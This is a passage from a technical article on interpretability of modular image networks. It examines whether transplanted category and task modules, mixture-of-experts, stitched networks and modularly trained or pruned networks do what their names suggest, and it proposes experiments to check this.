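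To reduce this, they blanked out the surrounding words. They also trained "find" and "filter" beforehand on another set of pictures in which the correct boxes were labelled. With both changes, the average score rose sharply to 0.47, still only about half the maximum, and accuracy was 2.5 points lower than the flexible version's. Scores also varied widely between objects. "Find" scored 0.71 for dogs and 0.05 for safety pins, so a module's name can be fairly accurate for a common object and useless for a rare one.

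Good answers, even on new kinds of question, are not a reliable sign that modules do what their names suggest. In three tests with unfamiliar combinations of modules, the visual network whose modules were least faithful to their names tended to do best. A version for questions about text gave the opposite result, with supervision of the modules raising the score on new kinds of question from 32.3 to 78.3.

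Work can also shift between modules in a transplant net, because the task module contains nearly all of the layers. Freezing the category module keeps its job from changing during transplanting, but that job was set earlier in the teacher net, where both halves learned together and training rewarded only the final answer. Zhang and colleagues chose where to cut the teacher net after it was trained.

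Category modules are also harder to check than a module like "find dogs". We can check whether a box that "find dogs" selects contains a dog, but the 64 channels of a cat module have no correct values to compare against. Zhang and colleagues define a category module as one that extracts "general features for a specific category". Without a way to tell when a feature is for cats, no measurement can show that a cat module fails to fit this definition.

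### What experts turn out to respond to

Researchers don't assign subjects to the experts in a mixture of experts. They usually name each expert after the pictures sent to it by the gate, which routes the inputs. They have hoped to trace errors to either the gate or a single expert, which would make such networks easier to diagnose. Krishnamurthy and Watkins (2021), in *Interpretability in Gated Modular Neural Networks*, found that errors can be traced this way, but that the usual training doesn't guarantee that the experts divide the task in a way people can interpret. The training failed to produce a good division even for MNIST digits and small pictures of clothing.

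The pictures an expert receives can also give a false idea of what it does. In *Beyond Routing*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026) trained convolutional networks without category labels. Each picture passes through three shared blocks of layers and then through two of 4, 8 or 16 experts. Judging by which pictures the gate sent to each expert, there seemed to be experts for trucks, birds and planes.

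The researchers then bypassed the gate and sent every picture through every expert, using a much broader collection with 1,854 kinds of object. One expert had seemed to prefer deer, but on these pictures it responded most strongly to grainy texture, which the deer photographs happened to share. Although the expert did respond to deer, "deer expert" was the wrong name for it.

The researchers also tested how well a simple classifier could distinguish categories using each expert's output. It did about equally well with each expert, even though the experts responded most strongly to different pictures. An expert that rarely receives trucks may therefore still carry enough information to distinguish a truck from a plane. The clearest division was between living and non-living things, which would put cats, dogs and horses together. This division recurred when the researchers retrained the networks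 from new starting points.

These were fairly small networks trained on a small dataset, and training with labels might produce experts closer to categories. In the large networks of *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021), experts matched classes closely in the last few layers but not in the early ones, where they may handle backgrounds and basic shapes common to all classes. A category module built from early layers may therefore not be specific to its category.

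Even when experts favour certain classes, the divisions between experts seldom match the class labels. *Revisiting Single-gated Mixtures of Experts* (2023) reports that many classes were split across several experts, and *Mixture of Experts in Image Classification* (2024) reports that single experts covered several scattered classes. In *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025), one expert handled mainly faces and cats, presumably because the two look alike.

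Related categories also tend to share experts. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) compared all 19,900 pairs of classes in a set of 200 and found that the experts overlapped more for related classes, including some that don't look alike. If related categories share parts when a network learns its own division, then giving cats and horses separate modules is the builders' decision and need not match any division in the features.

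Using more experts can divide the work more finely. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) replaced a layer of a large vision model with one that can hold very many experts with little computation. With 32 experts, one of them processed pictures of alligators, limousines and a quilt. With 256, many experts contributed only to pictures of one class or a closely related group. As the number of experts grew, switching off a single expert harmed performance on fewer classes. This is good evidence because it shows which results depend on an expert as well as which pictures reach it. Editing particular combinations of experts also reduced a demographic bias in a face classifier.

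### Parts that specialise by themselves

Clear specialisation occurs in ordinary image networks, sometimes without anyone planning it. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) studies networks in which a layer divides into branches that can't exchange information until they rejoin. The designers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, split its first two layers this way so that it would fit on two graphics processors. After training, one branch contained filters for black-and-white edges and the other, filters for colour.

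The same division appears whenever people retrain AlexNet. It also appears in other designs with two early branches, and when the training pictures show places instead of objects. It recurs too reliably to be a random accident of training.

Voss and colleagues found an even clearer case in InceptionV1, another image classifier. One branch of a layer contains 96 of the layer's 480 units and all 30 of its curve-related features. If each feature had an independent one-in-five chance of being in that branch, the probability that all 30 would be there is 0.2³⁰, or about 1 in 10²¹.

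This branch has larger filters than its neighbours, which might suit curves. But the corresponding branch one layer earlier has filters of the same size and specialises in colour, so filter size can't explain both specialisations. The evidence is weaker elsewhere. In the later layers of AlexNet, the researchers found only dozens of small clusters, which they had trouble distinguishing from noise.

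They suggest that a branch specialises because its layers reinforce each other. If the first layer of a branch happens to have more colour filters, the next layer in that branch will build more features from colour, which makes colour filters more useful in the first layer. Networks without branches show traces of the same division, so the branches may follow a division that would exist without them. When the researchers analysed the connections between the first two layers of an unbranched InceptionV1, the strongest pattern separated colour from black and white.

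This is the best evidence that a separate part of an image network can have a simple description that people would recognise, but the descriptions are of visual features such as colour, curves and fine detail. *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022) describes branches of image-generating networks that separated pictures of animals into channels such as fur and whiskers. None of these divisions separates one animal from another. If the early layers of a network naturally divide by colour and fineness, "colour module" would describe an early part better than "cat module". These findings also rest mostly on what units respond to, not on ablation.

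### Separate functions in the same units

A test can also fail to find specialisation because the experimenter looked at the wrong parts. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 11 simple tasks from cognition experiments. For one comparison, they chose two tasks that should have little in common. One requires responding in the opposite direction to a signal, and the other requires judging which of two signals is stronger.

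The researchers looked for a double dissociation between two sets of units, then repeated the search with *directions*, which are weighted combinations of units, such as a sum or a difference. A group of directions spans a *subspace*. They scored each attempt by how much the removals harmed the intended task, with a deduction for harm to the other task. The table gives the scores for networks with tanh activation functions and networks with softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU.

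| What the experimenters removed | Score with tanh | Score with softplus |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of single units | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Subspaces at right angles to each other | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Subspaces at any angle | 0.47 | 0.70 |

With tanh, the two tasks were partly separable because the network kept them in different directions across the same units. Testing single units would have given no sign of this modular organisation, and an improved search for the best sets of units still gave a score of only 0.08. With softplus, the two tasks also had separate units.

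VGG-16 uses ReLUs, so its units may be closer to the softplus case, though image classification is a very different task from these. Either way, tests of a cat module should include directions as well as single channels. An adapter forms weighted sums of channels, so it could pick out a direction that matters for cats even if every channel also served other purposes. A person who inspected the channels one at a time might miss that direction.

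Saha and colleagues also tested trained vision models. They looked for one subspace that represents a picture's content and another that represents its artistic style, rather than removing parts of the model and measuring performance. Each picture in their test set shared its content with 99 others and its style with a different 99. They retrieved each picture's nearest neighbours in each subspace. In Swin-Base, a vision Transformer, neighbours in the content subspace shared the picture's content 5.3 times as often as neighbours in the style subspace did. Neighbours in the style subspace shared its style 16.1 times as often as those in the content subspace. When the researchers were limited to sorting individual units into two groups, both ratios were close to 1.

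This shows that information about content and style can be separated in the model's features, but not that the model uses the two separately when it recognises an object. The researchers identify the missing experiment, which is to remove the content subspace and check whether the model fails to recognise objects but can still judge texture.

### A test for a cat module

These experiments suggest a practical way to test whether a cat module does only the job it is named for, by swapping it for other modules and then removing parts of it. Both steps need some care, because the obvious versions would give misleading results.

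Swapping the cat module for the horse module is informative only with new adapters, because with the old ones cat recognition would collapse even if the two modules had the same features in a different order. Back-distillation needs a teacher net for each module, so the experimenters would first train new upper layers to recognise cats from the frozen horse module's features. They would do the same for the cat module, using the same pictures and number of weights.

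Testing a cat module by training fresh upper layers on top of it would also require two modules for comparison: the original ImageNet layers and layers with random weights. Béna and Goodman faced a similar problem in 2021. When they retrained a module's whole output stage, the module could identify digits very well even if its recurrent weights were random and untrained. They solved this by forcing the information through five units. Fresh upper layers of a classifier are far more powerful than that output stage, so they might produce a good result with very little help from the cat module.

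Suppose, with invented numbers, that cat recognition is 95% accurate with the cat module, 94% with the horse module and 80% with random layers. The cat module is then 15 points better than random layers, but the horse module is 14 points better, so only one point is specific to the cat module. If the horse module reached only 85%, 10 of the 15 points would be specific to the cat module, and "cat module" would be a reasonable name.

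Swapping the module should have these effects if the name is accurate:

- Cat classification and cat segmentation should both get worse, since a category module is supposed to serve every task. If only classification suffers, the module has probably kept part of its teacher's task.
- The reverse swap should harm horses. If the cat module is best for every animal, it's just a better set of general features.
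- The existing scores for horses shouldn't change at all, but the wiring guarantees this, so it doesn't count as evidence.

Ablation inside the module can then show which features are responsible. The experimenters would attach two sets of upper layers to the frozen cat module, one trained to recognize cats and the other horses. Using half of the pictures, they would search for a few directions whose removal harms cat recognition but spares horse recognition, and for others that do the reverse. They would then test both groups of directions on the remaining pictures and compare them with the same number of random directions. A double dissociation would be real evidence of separate features, because both animals' features come from the same module and nobody chose separate paths for them. If every removal that harmed cat recognition harmed horse recognition equally, the module would consist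 of general features for furry animals, or for photographs of any kind.

Another check takes less compute because it needs no training. Following Tangtartharakul and Storrs, the experimenters could send thousands of pictures of all kinds through the cat module and see which ones activate each channel most. This might show that a channel that seems to respond to cats responds even more strongly to something else, such as carpets.

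The same approach would work for a task module. In the transplanting experiments, the dog network's segmenter was less accurate for other animals than their original segmenters were. It isn't clear how much of that gap comes from imperfect adapters and how much from the segmenter having learned the shapes of dogs. To find out, the experimenters could connect the segmenter to the category module of a second, separately trained dog network. If it segmented dogs much more accurately than cats and horses under equal conditions, "dog segmenter" would be a more accurate label than "segmenter".

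The category modules that Zhang and colleagues used are so shallow that the cat and horse modules would probably be nearly interchangeable. Experimenters could repeat the test with cuts higher in the network, where the two modules should differ more. That would show where the name "cat module" starts to be accurate, and how much of the network different animals could then no longer share.

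## Whether features keep their meaning across an adapter

Suppose researchers have studied the dog classifier in its own network and found a unit in its upper layers that becomes active when a picture contains a muzzle. When the builders then connect the cat module, the same unit becomes active for many pictures of cats. The unit may be detecting the cats' muzzles, but it only weighs and adds the numbers that reach it, and those numbers now come through an adapter. The old description probably still holds if the adapter supplies the kind of features that the dog module received in training, but it is wrong if the adapter supplies something else that happens to give the right score, even though no weight in the dog module has changed.

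If features keep their meaning across an adapter, people inspecting a network with 20 categories and 5 tasks could study each task module once and apply what they learned to all 20 categories. Otherwise, they would have to study up to 100 category-task paths separately.

Features can lose their meaning across an adapter in two ways. The adapter's output can fall outside the range that the task module normally receives, where nobody has observed how the units behave. Or the output can look normal but stand for the wrong thing, for example if grass in an image produces the pattern of numbers that used to represent fur. No one seems to have tested a transplant net for either fault. The closest evidence comes from *model stitching*, in which researchers join the lower half of one frozen network to the upper half of another through a trained layer.

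### How stitching became a measure of similarity

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015 to study whether different networks learn equivalent features. They found that certain early layers of a network trained on photographs of places were compatible with AlexNet, as Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) recount in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*.

Bansal and colleagues used the method to decide between two views of what networks learn. In the "snowflakes" view, each network learns its own internal features, which are useless to any other network. In the "Anna Karenina" view, named after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same features. They measured the *stitching penalty*, which is the stitched network's error minus that of the network that supplied its upper layers. If that network is wrong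 on 5% of images and the stitched one on 7%, the penalty is 2 percentage points.

The penalties were small, at most about 3 points for networks that differed only in their random starting weights and about 5 points when one network had learned with labels and the other without. Bansal and colleagues took this as evidence for the Anna Karenina picture.

They limited the joining layer to weighted sums of the channels at each position, much like Zhang's one-pixel adapters, because success would mean little if the layer could learn any conversion. As a control, they stitched an untrained network with random weights to a trained one. The penalty was high, especially when the cut was far from the input.

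The control is less reassuring for cuts near the input. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) ran a similar control in *Model Stitching*. Some stitched networks with random lower layers were accurate when both cuts were near the input, because the joining layer can easily undo the effect of a few random layers. The cut in the transplanting experiments comes after only two convolutional layers, so a successful transplant is weak evidence that the cat module and the dog network share features.

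### Two ways to train the joining layer

Let f_S be the lower layers that the task module g_S was trained with, so that f_S(I) is what g_S normally receives for a picture I. As before, f is the category module, h the adapter and t the correct answer. Researchers usually train the joining layer in one of two ways:

Task-loss matching: choose h to minimise the average of L(g_S(h(f(I))), t)

Direct matching: choose h to minimise the average of ‖h(f(I)) − f_S(I)‖

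Task-loss matching needs labels and rewards only correct answers. Direct matching uses no labels. It runs the same picture through both sets of lower layers and makes the converted features as close as possible to those g_S would have received in its own network. In the earlier example where z₂ had no effect on the score, direct matching would constrain z₂ but task-loss matching would not.

If h consists only of weighted sums and constants, direct matching is a least-squares problem solvable in one step. A one-layer adapter with one-pixel filters has 4,160 unknowns, including constants, and a single picture gives 802,816 equations, one for each entry in the feature map. Neighbouring positions are so alike that builders would want more than one picture, but they wouldn't need many.

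### Accurate stitches between layers that don't correspond

Hernandez and colleagues trained 16 small image networks of 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10. For every ordered pair, they stitched each block of one network to each block of the other. Adapters trained on the task loss gave high accuracy whenever the features came from at least as far up their own network, proportionally, as the point where they entered the other. For example, features from near the top of one network worked well when fed in near the bottom of another. The researchers had expected each layer to have one or two close counterparts.

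They suggest two explanations. The features near the top might still hold everything the lower layers of the other network need, even if that is only the picture's class. Or the joining layer might be "hacking" the upper half by giving it unrealistic features that still produce the right answer.

To test the hacking explanation, the researchers trained a second set of joining layers by direct matching and measured how far each set's output was from the receiving network's normal features. The task-trained layers' output was usually farther away, as the explanation predicts, but not by the many orders of magnitude they had expected, so they drew no conclusion. They also joined middle layers to the first layer of a network, so the joining layer produced a picture. The pictures lost detail as the cut moved to higher layers, but showed no other clear pattern.

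*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) provides much stronger evidence. Balogh and Jelasity trained ten copies each of ResNet-18 and ViT-Ti, a small vision Transformer, on CIFAR-10, varying only the starting weights. They then stitched each network to itself, which amounts to skipping or repeating some of its blocks. Under a sensible measure, each block should be most similar to itself. They also stitched different copies together, where each block should be most similar to the block at the same depth. The table gives the share of blocks matched correctly under each measure. The last row gives the share expected from guessing among the 8 blocks in ResNet-18 or the 12 in ViT-Ti.

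| Measure of similarity | ResNet-18, same network | ViT-Ti, same network | ResNet-18, different copies | ViT-Ti, different copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after task-loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Accuracy after direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Distance left after direct matching | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Guessing | 12.50% | 8.33% | 12.50% | 8.33% |

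With task-loss matching, a block scored as less similar to itself than to some other block in 29 of 80 cases for ResNet-18 and 91 of 120 for ViT-Ti. Some of these failures may be near-ties, since many of the stitched networks were about equally accurate. But a measure that gives nearly the same score to neighbouring and distant blocks can't show that features correspond. Direct matching was much better within a network and between copies of ResNet-18, but judged by accuracy, it was little better than guessing between copies of ViT-Ti.

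The researchers started every task-trained joining layer from the direct-matching solution. When a block is stitched to itself, that solution passes everything through unchanged, so training on the task loss began with a perfect match and moved away from it.

### Testing whether the stitched features are normal

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the joining layers were producing features unlike any the receiving network normally gets. To test this, they trained a separate detector for each layer. Each detector is a classifier trained first on the layer's normal features for CIFAR-10 pictures, and then on the features the same layer produces for a large set of unrelated pictures. Its class scores combine into one number, the *energy*, which training makes low for normal features and high for unfamiliar ones.

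They then gave the detector the joining layer's output for ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and used the AUROC to measure how well energy separated it from the normal features. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen stitched feature map has a higher energy than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means complete separation.

With task-loss matching, the stitched networks were usually very accurate, but the AUROC was close to 1 for most pairs of layers. In some cases the features were abnormal even when a block was stitched to itself. With direct matching, the features looked abnormal only when the stitched network's accuracy was low. Problems with an adapter trained by direct matching would therefore tend to show up as low accuracy, while an adapter trained on the task loss could give correct answers with features that no one has studied.

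Task-loss matching did produce normal-looking features when Balogh and Jelasity joined an early layer to itself or to the layer at the same depth in another copy. The transplanting experiments also join early layers at the same depth, but Balogh and Jelasity's networks had all learned the same ten classes, so the receiving network could use its features in the usual way.

### Networks that use different information

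Normal-looking features could still represent the wrong thing. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) show in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that stitching can succeed even when two networks have learned to use entirely different information.

The simplest experiments used MNIST digits with coloured backgrounds. One network was trained on plain patches of ten colours, with no digits, and another on ordinary greyscale digits. A joining layer then connected the lower layers of the colour network to the upper layers of the digit network, and was trained to give each colour its own digit label. At every cut tried, the stitched network was 100% accurate on colour patches, even though its upper layers had learned to recognise shapes and the patches contained none. The digit network was 99.0% accurate on digits.

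Smith and colleagues also replaced the lower layers with random numbers, drawing one random set of feature values for each class and adding noise to make thousands of variations. The digit network could classify these too. They then repeated the experiment with ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In another test, they ran photographs from ten ImageNet classes through the lower layers of an ImageNet network and into the upper layers of a network trained to recognise ten kinds of birdsong.

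| Where the join comes | Random clusters into the ImageNet network | Photographs into the birdsong network |
|---|---|---|
| Before block 1 | 4.77% | 15.40% |
| Before block 2 | 4.11% | 19.00% |
| Before block 3 | 96.59% | 25.00% |
| Before block 4 | 100% | 46.20% |
| Before block 5 | 100% | 75.60% |
| Before the final layer | 100% | 88.40% |
| Receiving network on its own task | 76.13% | 77.98% |

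The likely explanation is that features near the top of a network form a separate cluster for each class. A joining layer only has to map each cluster on one side to a cluster on the other, regardless of whether the clusters have anything in common. Accuracy fell when the researchers made the clusters overlap by adding more noise to the random features.

Joins at early layers mostly failed in these larger networks. The researchers trained each joining layer for only 20 rounds without adjusting the settings, so longer training might have succeeded. But the clustering explanation also predicts that early joins are harder, because early features don't separate the classes well. That explanation applies less to Zhang's five-layer cat module than to a module cut near the top.

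Another experiment is close to a transplant. Smith and colleagues cut a digit-recognition network, rejoined it with an added layer, and trained that layer with every label moved up by one, so that a 0 had to come out as a 1 and a 1 as a 2. This worked, particularly at the later cuts. The upper half did not change, but anyone who relied on its old labels would misread every digit.

### Invariance-aware stitching

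Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) propose a stricter test in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. A network ignores many differences between pictures. If two networks rely on the same information, the second should treat two pictures as similar whenever the first treats them as identical.

The researchers start with a real picture and an image of random noise. They adjust the noise for 200 steps, until the lower half of the first network produces almost the same features for it as for the real picture. They repeat this for every training picture, then train the joining layer on the resulting synthetic pictures. The training target is the second network's response to each synthetic picture. They then test the stitched network on ordinary pictures.

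Suppose the first network recognises cats only by a coloured pixel that someone added to every picture of a cat. Its synthetic "cat" picture then needs only the right pixel. That picture is noise to the second network, which recognises cats by their appearance, so its response has nothing to do with cats. The joining layer learns a useless conversion and fails on real pictures. If both networks relied on the same features, the synthetic picture would contain them and the conversion would work.

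In their main experiments, Athanasiadis and colleagues used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and joined four lower halves to the same upper half. The first came from the same network, the second from a copy with different starting weights, the third from a network trained mostly without labels, and the fourth from a network that relied on coloured pixels. Ordinary stitching gave high similarity in the deep layers for all four. With the synthetic pictures, similarity fell faster for each successive lower half, and for the fourth it quickly dropped to chance.

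They also added coloured pixels that neither network had met in training. With ordinary stitching, the joining layers learned to use these pixels, under both direct matching and methods that compare outputs. Direct matching on ordinary pictures is therefore safer than task-loss matching, but it can still fail. Synthetic pictures greatly reduced the problem when the second network supplied the targets, but made little difference when training used plain labels, which contain no information about how the second network responds.

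The main findings held for other networks, including VGG-16, where one join was at the convolutional layer where Zhang and colleagues made their cut. The researchers acknowledge that no one has a true measure of similarity to check theirs against, so they judge it by whether the results make intuitive sense. One such check failed in a larger Transformer, where one version of the method couldn't find the trivial solution for joining a network to itself.

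### Why the concern applies to back-distillation

Back-distillation puts many more constraints on the adapter than task-loss matching does, but they all apply to the adapter and task module together. Its loss has no term for the distance between h(f(I)) and f_S(I), the features that the task module would normally receive.

The only information from f_S is the average size of its features. Zhang and colleagues use it to rescale the cat module's output before the adapter's convolutions, so it doesn't control what those convolutions produce. The pseudo-gradients also don't change when the adapter's output shifts by a constant, because a constant has no slope. In the earlier example of the unit computing ReLU(2z − 6), a shift that lowers z from 5 to 1 would switch the unit off without changing the distillation term. Labels would reveal such a shift only if it affected the score.

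A more basic problem for classification is that a perfectly faithful adapter, one whose output always equalled f_S(I), would reproduce the dog classifier's ordinary score and so reject cats. To make the dog classifier work for cats, an adapter has to change the meaning of at least some features, as the joining layer did when it turned each 0 into a 1.

The change could still be orderly. If the adapter maps the texture of cat fur to the features that used to represent dog fur, then a unit for a dog's muzzle might become a unit for a cat's muzzle. Only one word of its description would change, and people could reuse most of what they knew about the module. At the other extreme, the adapter could use combinations of features that never occurred in the dog network. Zhang and colleagues designed the method with the orderly case in mind, since they chose mammals for their similar structure, but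 their experiments don't show which case occurs.

The same argument applies to the dog segmenter if it normally leaves cats unmarked. But if it outlines any furry animal, it could work with a faithful adapter. Running the original segmenter on pictures of cats would quickly show which it does.

The problem may be mild in the published transplants. The category modules probably started from the same ImageNet weights, so their features should be similar once the adapter undoes the shuffled channel order. Early layers at matching depths were the exception in Balogh and Jelasity's test. Mai and colleagues found that a joining layer can produce normal features even when it is trained to reproduce only the receiving network's final features. Its output was about as close to the network's usual features at the join as the output of a layer trained to match those features directly.

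In that experiment, however, the target was the receiving network's own behaviour on the same picture, whereas back-distillation uses the behaviour of a different network, the teacher. Mai and colleagues also found that direct matching at a low join left only tiny differences there but much larger ones in the final features, probably because the frozen layers amplified small errors. Features can therefore look right at the adapter and still lose their usual meaning in later layers, so a test has to examine both.

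Moving the cut higher would make "cat module" a more accurate name. But the modules would then join where networks cluster pictures by class, and where Balogh and Jelasity found abnormal features even between corresponding layers. Builders may have to choose between an accurately named category module and a task module whose old description still applies.

### A check that could be run

Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the adapter's output with what the dog module normally receives. That comparison would require the finished transplant net, the complete dog network and some unlabelled pictures.

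The experimenters would train a detector like Balogh and Jelasity's on the features that enter the dog module in its own network, then give it the adapter's output for pictures of cats. Pictures of cats might produce slightly unusual features even without an adapter, so the experimenters would also need the dog network's own features for the same pictures as a baseline. If the AUROC were 0.60 for the baseline and 0.65 for the adapter (invented numbers), the adapter's output would be about as normal as one could expect. If it were 0.99 for the adapter, knowledge of the dog module's units would be a poor guide to their behaviour on cats. Balogh and Jelasity trained 130 detectors because they tested so many layers, but this experiment would need only one for each task module.

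The experimenters could next check what individual filters respond to, using the body-part measure from the 2017 paper by Zhang, Wu and Zhu. They would find the filters in the dog module that match dogs' heads, then apply the same measure to cat pictures that arrive through the adapter. If a filter matched the head in 70% of dog pictures and 65% of cat pictures, it would have kept its role. If it matched the head in 15% of cat pictures while the cat classifier still worked, the classifier's score would have to depend on something else. Running cat pictures through the original dog network would again give a baseline, because some filters may respond only to dogs' heads.

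An easier test could use the shuffled channels. Zhang and colleagues know how they reordered the cat module's output, so they could look at the 64 × 64 grid of weights in a one-layer adapter to see whether it mainly restores the original order. One large weight in each row, in the position that undoes the shuffle, would be good evidence that the adapter keeps the features' identities. Weights spread over the whole grid would be harder to interpret, since they could reflect either an orderly change from dog to cat or an arbitrary one.

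All of this is worth repeating at several cuts, with adapters trained by task loss, by back-distillation and by direct matching. The directly matched adapter would probably preserve the dog module's features most faithfully but be the worst at finding cats. Comparing the three would show how much of the features' meaning must be lost for an adapter to perform its task.

### Agreeing on the meaning beforehand

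Designers can instead agree on what the features mean before training the modules. *Neural Interoperability Protocols* (Bagheri, 2026) proposes public specifications that define what the features passed between networks represent, which values are valid, and what the receiving network must be able to compute from them. In one version, each network trains on its own task loss plus a penalty when a fixed public decoder can't recover the agreed meaning from its features.

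Bagheri tested this first on small Transformers that had to retrieve stored associations. Two networks could be equally good at the task and still be unable to use each other's features. Networks trained towards a shared meaning often could use them without an adapter fitted to that pair. Bagheri cautions that success between the tested networks doesn't prove that a network will handle every valid input correctly.

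In a net with 20 categories and 5 tasks, such a specification could replace up to 100 separately fitted adapters with one documented interface. But every module would have to be trained for that interface from the start, whereas transplanting is meant to reuse networks that were built without a shared interface.

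## Whether modular networks compute in a simpler way

A cat module with an accurate name is still a stack of ordinary filters, and explaining why it produces a certain feature requires tracing the computation inside it. Modules would help more if that computation were simpler than in an ordinary network. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether it is, but several researchers have done so in other networks that they made modular or sparse.

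Most of these papers measure simplicity with circuits. They find the circuit for one class, such as cats, and count its nodes or edges. A node is usually a single unit or channel, and an edge is a weight that connects two nodes. They repeat the search for other classes and count the nodes the circuits share. By this measure, a network is simpler if its circuits are small and overlap little.

Circuit size depends on the search as well as on the network. The search method in *Certified Circuits* (2026) found much smaller and more accurate circuits than a standard method did in the same image networks. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) searched a vision Transformer several times for the same class and got circuits that shared a core but differed in their other edges. Their circuits for two breeds of corgi shared far more edges than those for a corgi and a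 revolver, so some overlap between related classes is to be expected.

Overlap also depends on what counts as a node. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that in language models, circuits made of large components were very similar for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but too inconsistent to describe it in general. A fair comparison of two networks therefore needs the same search method, the same kind of node and equally accurate circuits.

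### How far ordinary networks divide into clusters

Networks might already be modular without anyone designing them that way. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for clusters in the weights alone. They treated each channel of a convolutional network as a point and linked it to the channels in the neighbouring layers. The strength of a link was the sum of the absolute values of the filter weights behind it. A program then sorted the points into 12 clusters and scored the result by its *normalised cut*, or n-cut:

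n-cut = the sum over all clusters of (link strength leaving the cluster) / (total link strength of the cluster's points)

The n-cut adds up the fraction of each cluster's link strength that leaves the cluster. If two clusters have total link strengths of 10 and 20, and 2 leaves each, the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/20 = 0.3. A low n-cut means that the network divides easily into clusters. If an evenly connected network were split at random into 12 equal clusters, 11/12 of each cluster's link strength would leave it, so the n-cut would be 11. Small convolutional networks had n-cuts between 10.90 and 10.95 before training.

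A few very strong weights could create clusters by luck, so Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer and measured how easily the shuffled copies divided into clusters. They tested six networks that others had trained on ImageNet, including VGG-16, the design used in the transplanting experiments. All six were easier to divide than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Smaller networks gave mixed results. A version of VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 usually divided no better than its shuffled copies unless the researchers used both pruning and dropout.

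In another experiment, Filan and colleagues trained simple networks on pictures of two digits side by side. Networks that had to add the digits became more clusterable, relative to shuffled copies, than networks trained on pictures where both digits were always the same. This suggests that clusters can form when a task has separable parts, since adding allows one group of units to process the left digit while another processes the right. But the n-cut is calculated without any pictures, so it can't show what a cluster does.

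The researchers also trained networks to be clusterable by adding a penalty based on the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. This worked with little loss of accuracy. Calculating the penalty takes a lot of computation, so they tried it only on a small network with images of digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels.

### Training a network to form clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, used a cheaper measure. They divided the units on both sides of a layer into k clusters and calculated the layer's *clusterability*, C, from its weights W:

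C = (sum of W² over connections inside clusters) / (sum of W² over all connections)

Squaring makes large weights count more than small ones. C is 1 when no connection crosses between clusters and about 1/k when the weights are spread evenly. If the connections inside clusters have weights 3 and 1 and those between clusters have weights 1 and 1, C is 10/12, or 0.83. The researchers then trained the network on both goals at once:

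Loss = task loss − λC

The paper gives λ as 40 in one place and 20 in another. With four clusters, C rose from 0.24 to 0.97 in Pythia-70m, a small language model, after two rounds of further training, so it's easy to make a layer's wiring modular.

Their main image network was a small one that sorted CIFAR-10 pictures into ten classes, using one convolutional layer with 16 filters followed by fully connected layers of 64 units. The researchers divided one 64-by-64 layer into four clusters and tested each cluster in two ways. In the "on" test, they switched off the other three clusters to see whether that cluster alone was enough to recognise a class. In the "off" test, they switched off only that cluster to see whether the network needed it to recognise the class.

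The clusters specialised to some extent. One mainly handled ships but also helped with aeroplanes and birds, perhaps because all three have a pointed front. However, clusters in the ordinary network specialised by class just as much, so the extra training had made the wiring more modular without making the clusters more specialised. Béna and Goodman's two-digit networks also had highly modular wiring and only weak specialisation. When the researchers trained Gemma, a larger language model, for modularity on chemistry questions, its clusters didn't specialise by topic and its answers got worse.

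The modular network did have smaller circuits. For each class, the researchers used a program to repeatedly remove connections that the class didn't need, then counted the remaining parameters. On average, the ordinary network's circuits had 61.25% more parameters than the modular network's, so the modular circuits were about 38% smaller.

The new loss might have achieved this just by deleting connections between clusters. Golechha and colleagues reply that only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters, or 0.4%, are such connections. That figure seems to be a mistake, because four equal clusters in a 64-by-64 layer have 1,024 connections inside them and 3,072 between them. The reply still holds, since 3,072 is only 1.1% of the network's parameters.

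It's less clear how much of the computation became simpler. The first fully connected layer joins 4,096 inputs to 64 units, so it has 262,144 weights, about 97% of the network. Each of those units that a class doesn't need removes 4,096 weights from its circuit. The circuits could therefore be smaller because each class uses fewer of the 64 units, while the rest of the computation is much the same as before.

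The researchers also argue from theory that a modular layer is simpler. Each ReLU is either on or off, so a group of 64 has up to 2⁶⁴ patterns of activity, while four separate groups of 16 have up to 4 × 2¹⁶ = 262,144 in total. Someone who can study the groups one at a time therefore has far fewer patterns to examine. But the layers above receive all four groups together, and their patterns can still combine in up to 2⁶⁴ ways.

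The title of the February 2025 version said that modular training "aids interpretability". The July 2025 revision withdrew that claim and concluded that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected", though it kept the finding that the circuits were smaller.

### Pruning a network after training

Pruning produces a modular network with less work, because it starts with a working network and deletes the weights that seem to matter least. Siyu Zhang, who was not involved in *Network Transplanting*, tested whether pruning also simplifies the computation in *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026). The main network tested was DeiT-III, a vision Transformer that sorts pictures into 1,000 ImageNet classes.

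A pruning method called Wanda scored each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input, then deleted the 70% or 90% with the lowest scores. Brief retraining recovered some of the lost accuracy. Siyu Zhang measured how modular the weights were by subtracting the network's n-cut from the average n-cut of shuffled copies, and called the difference the *modularity gap*.

| | Original | 70% of weights removed | 90% of weights removed |
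|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.7% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
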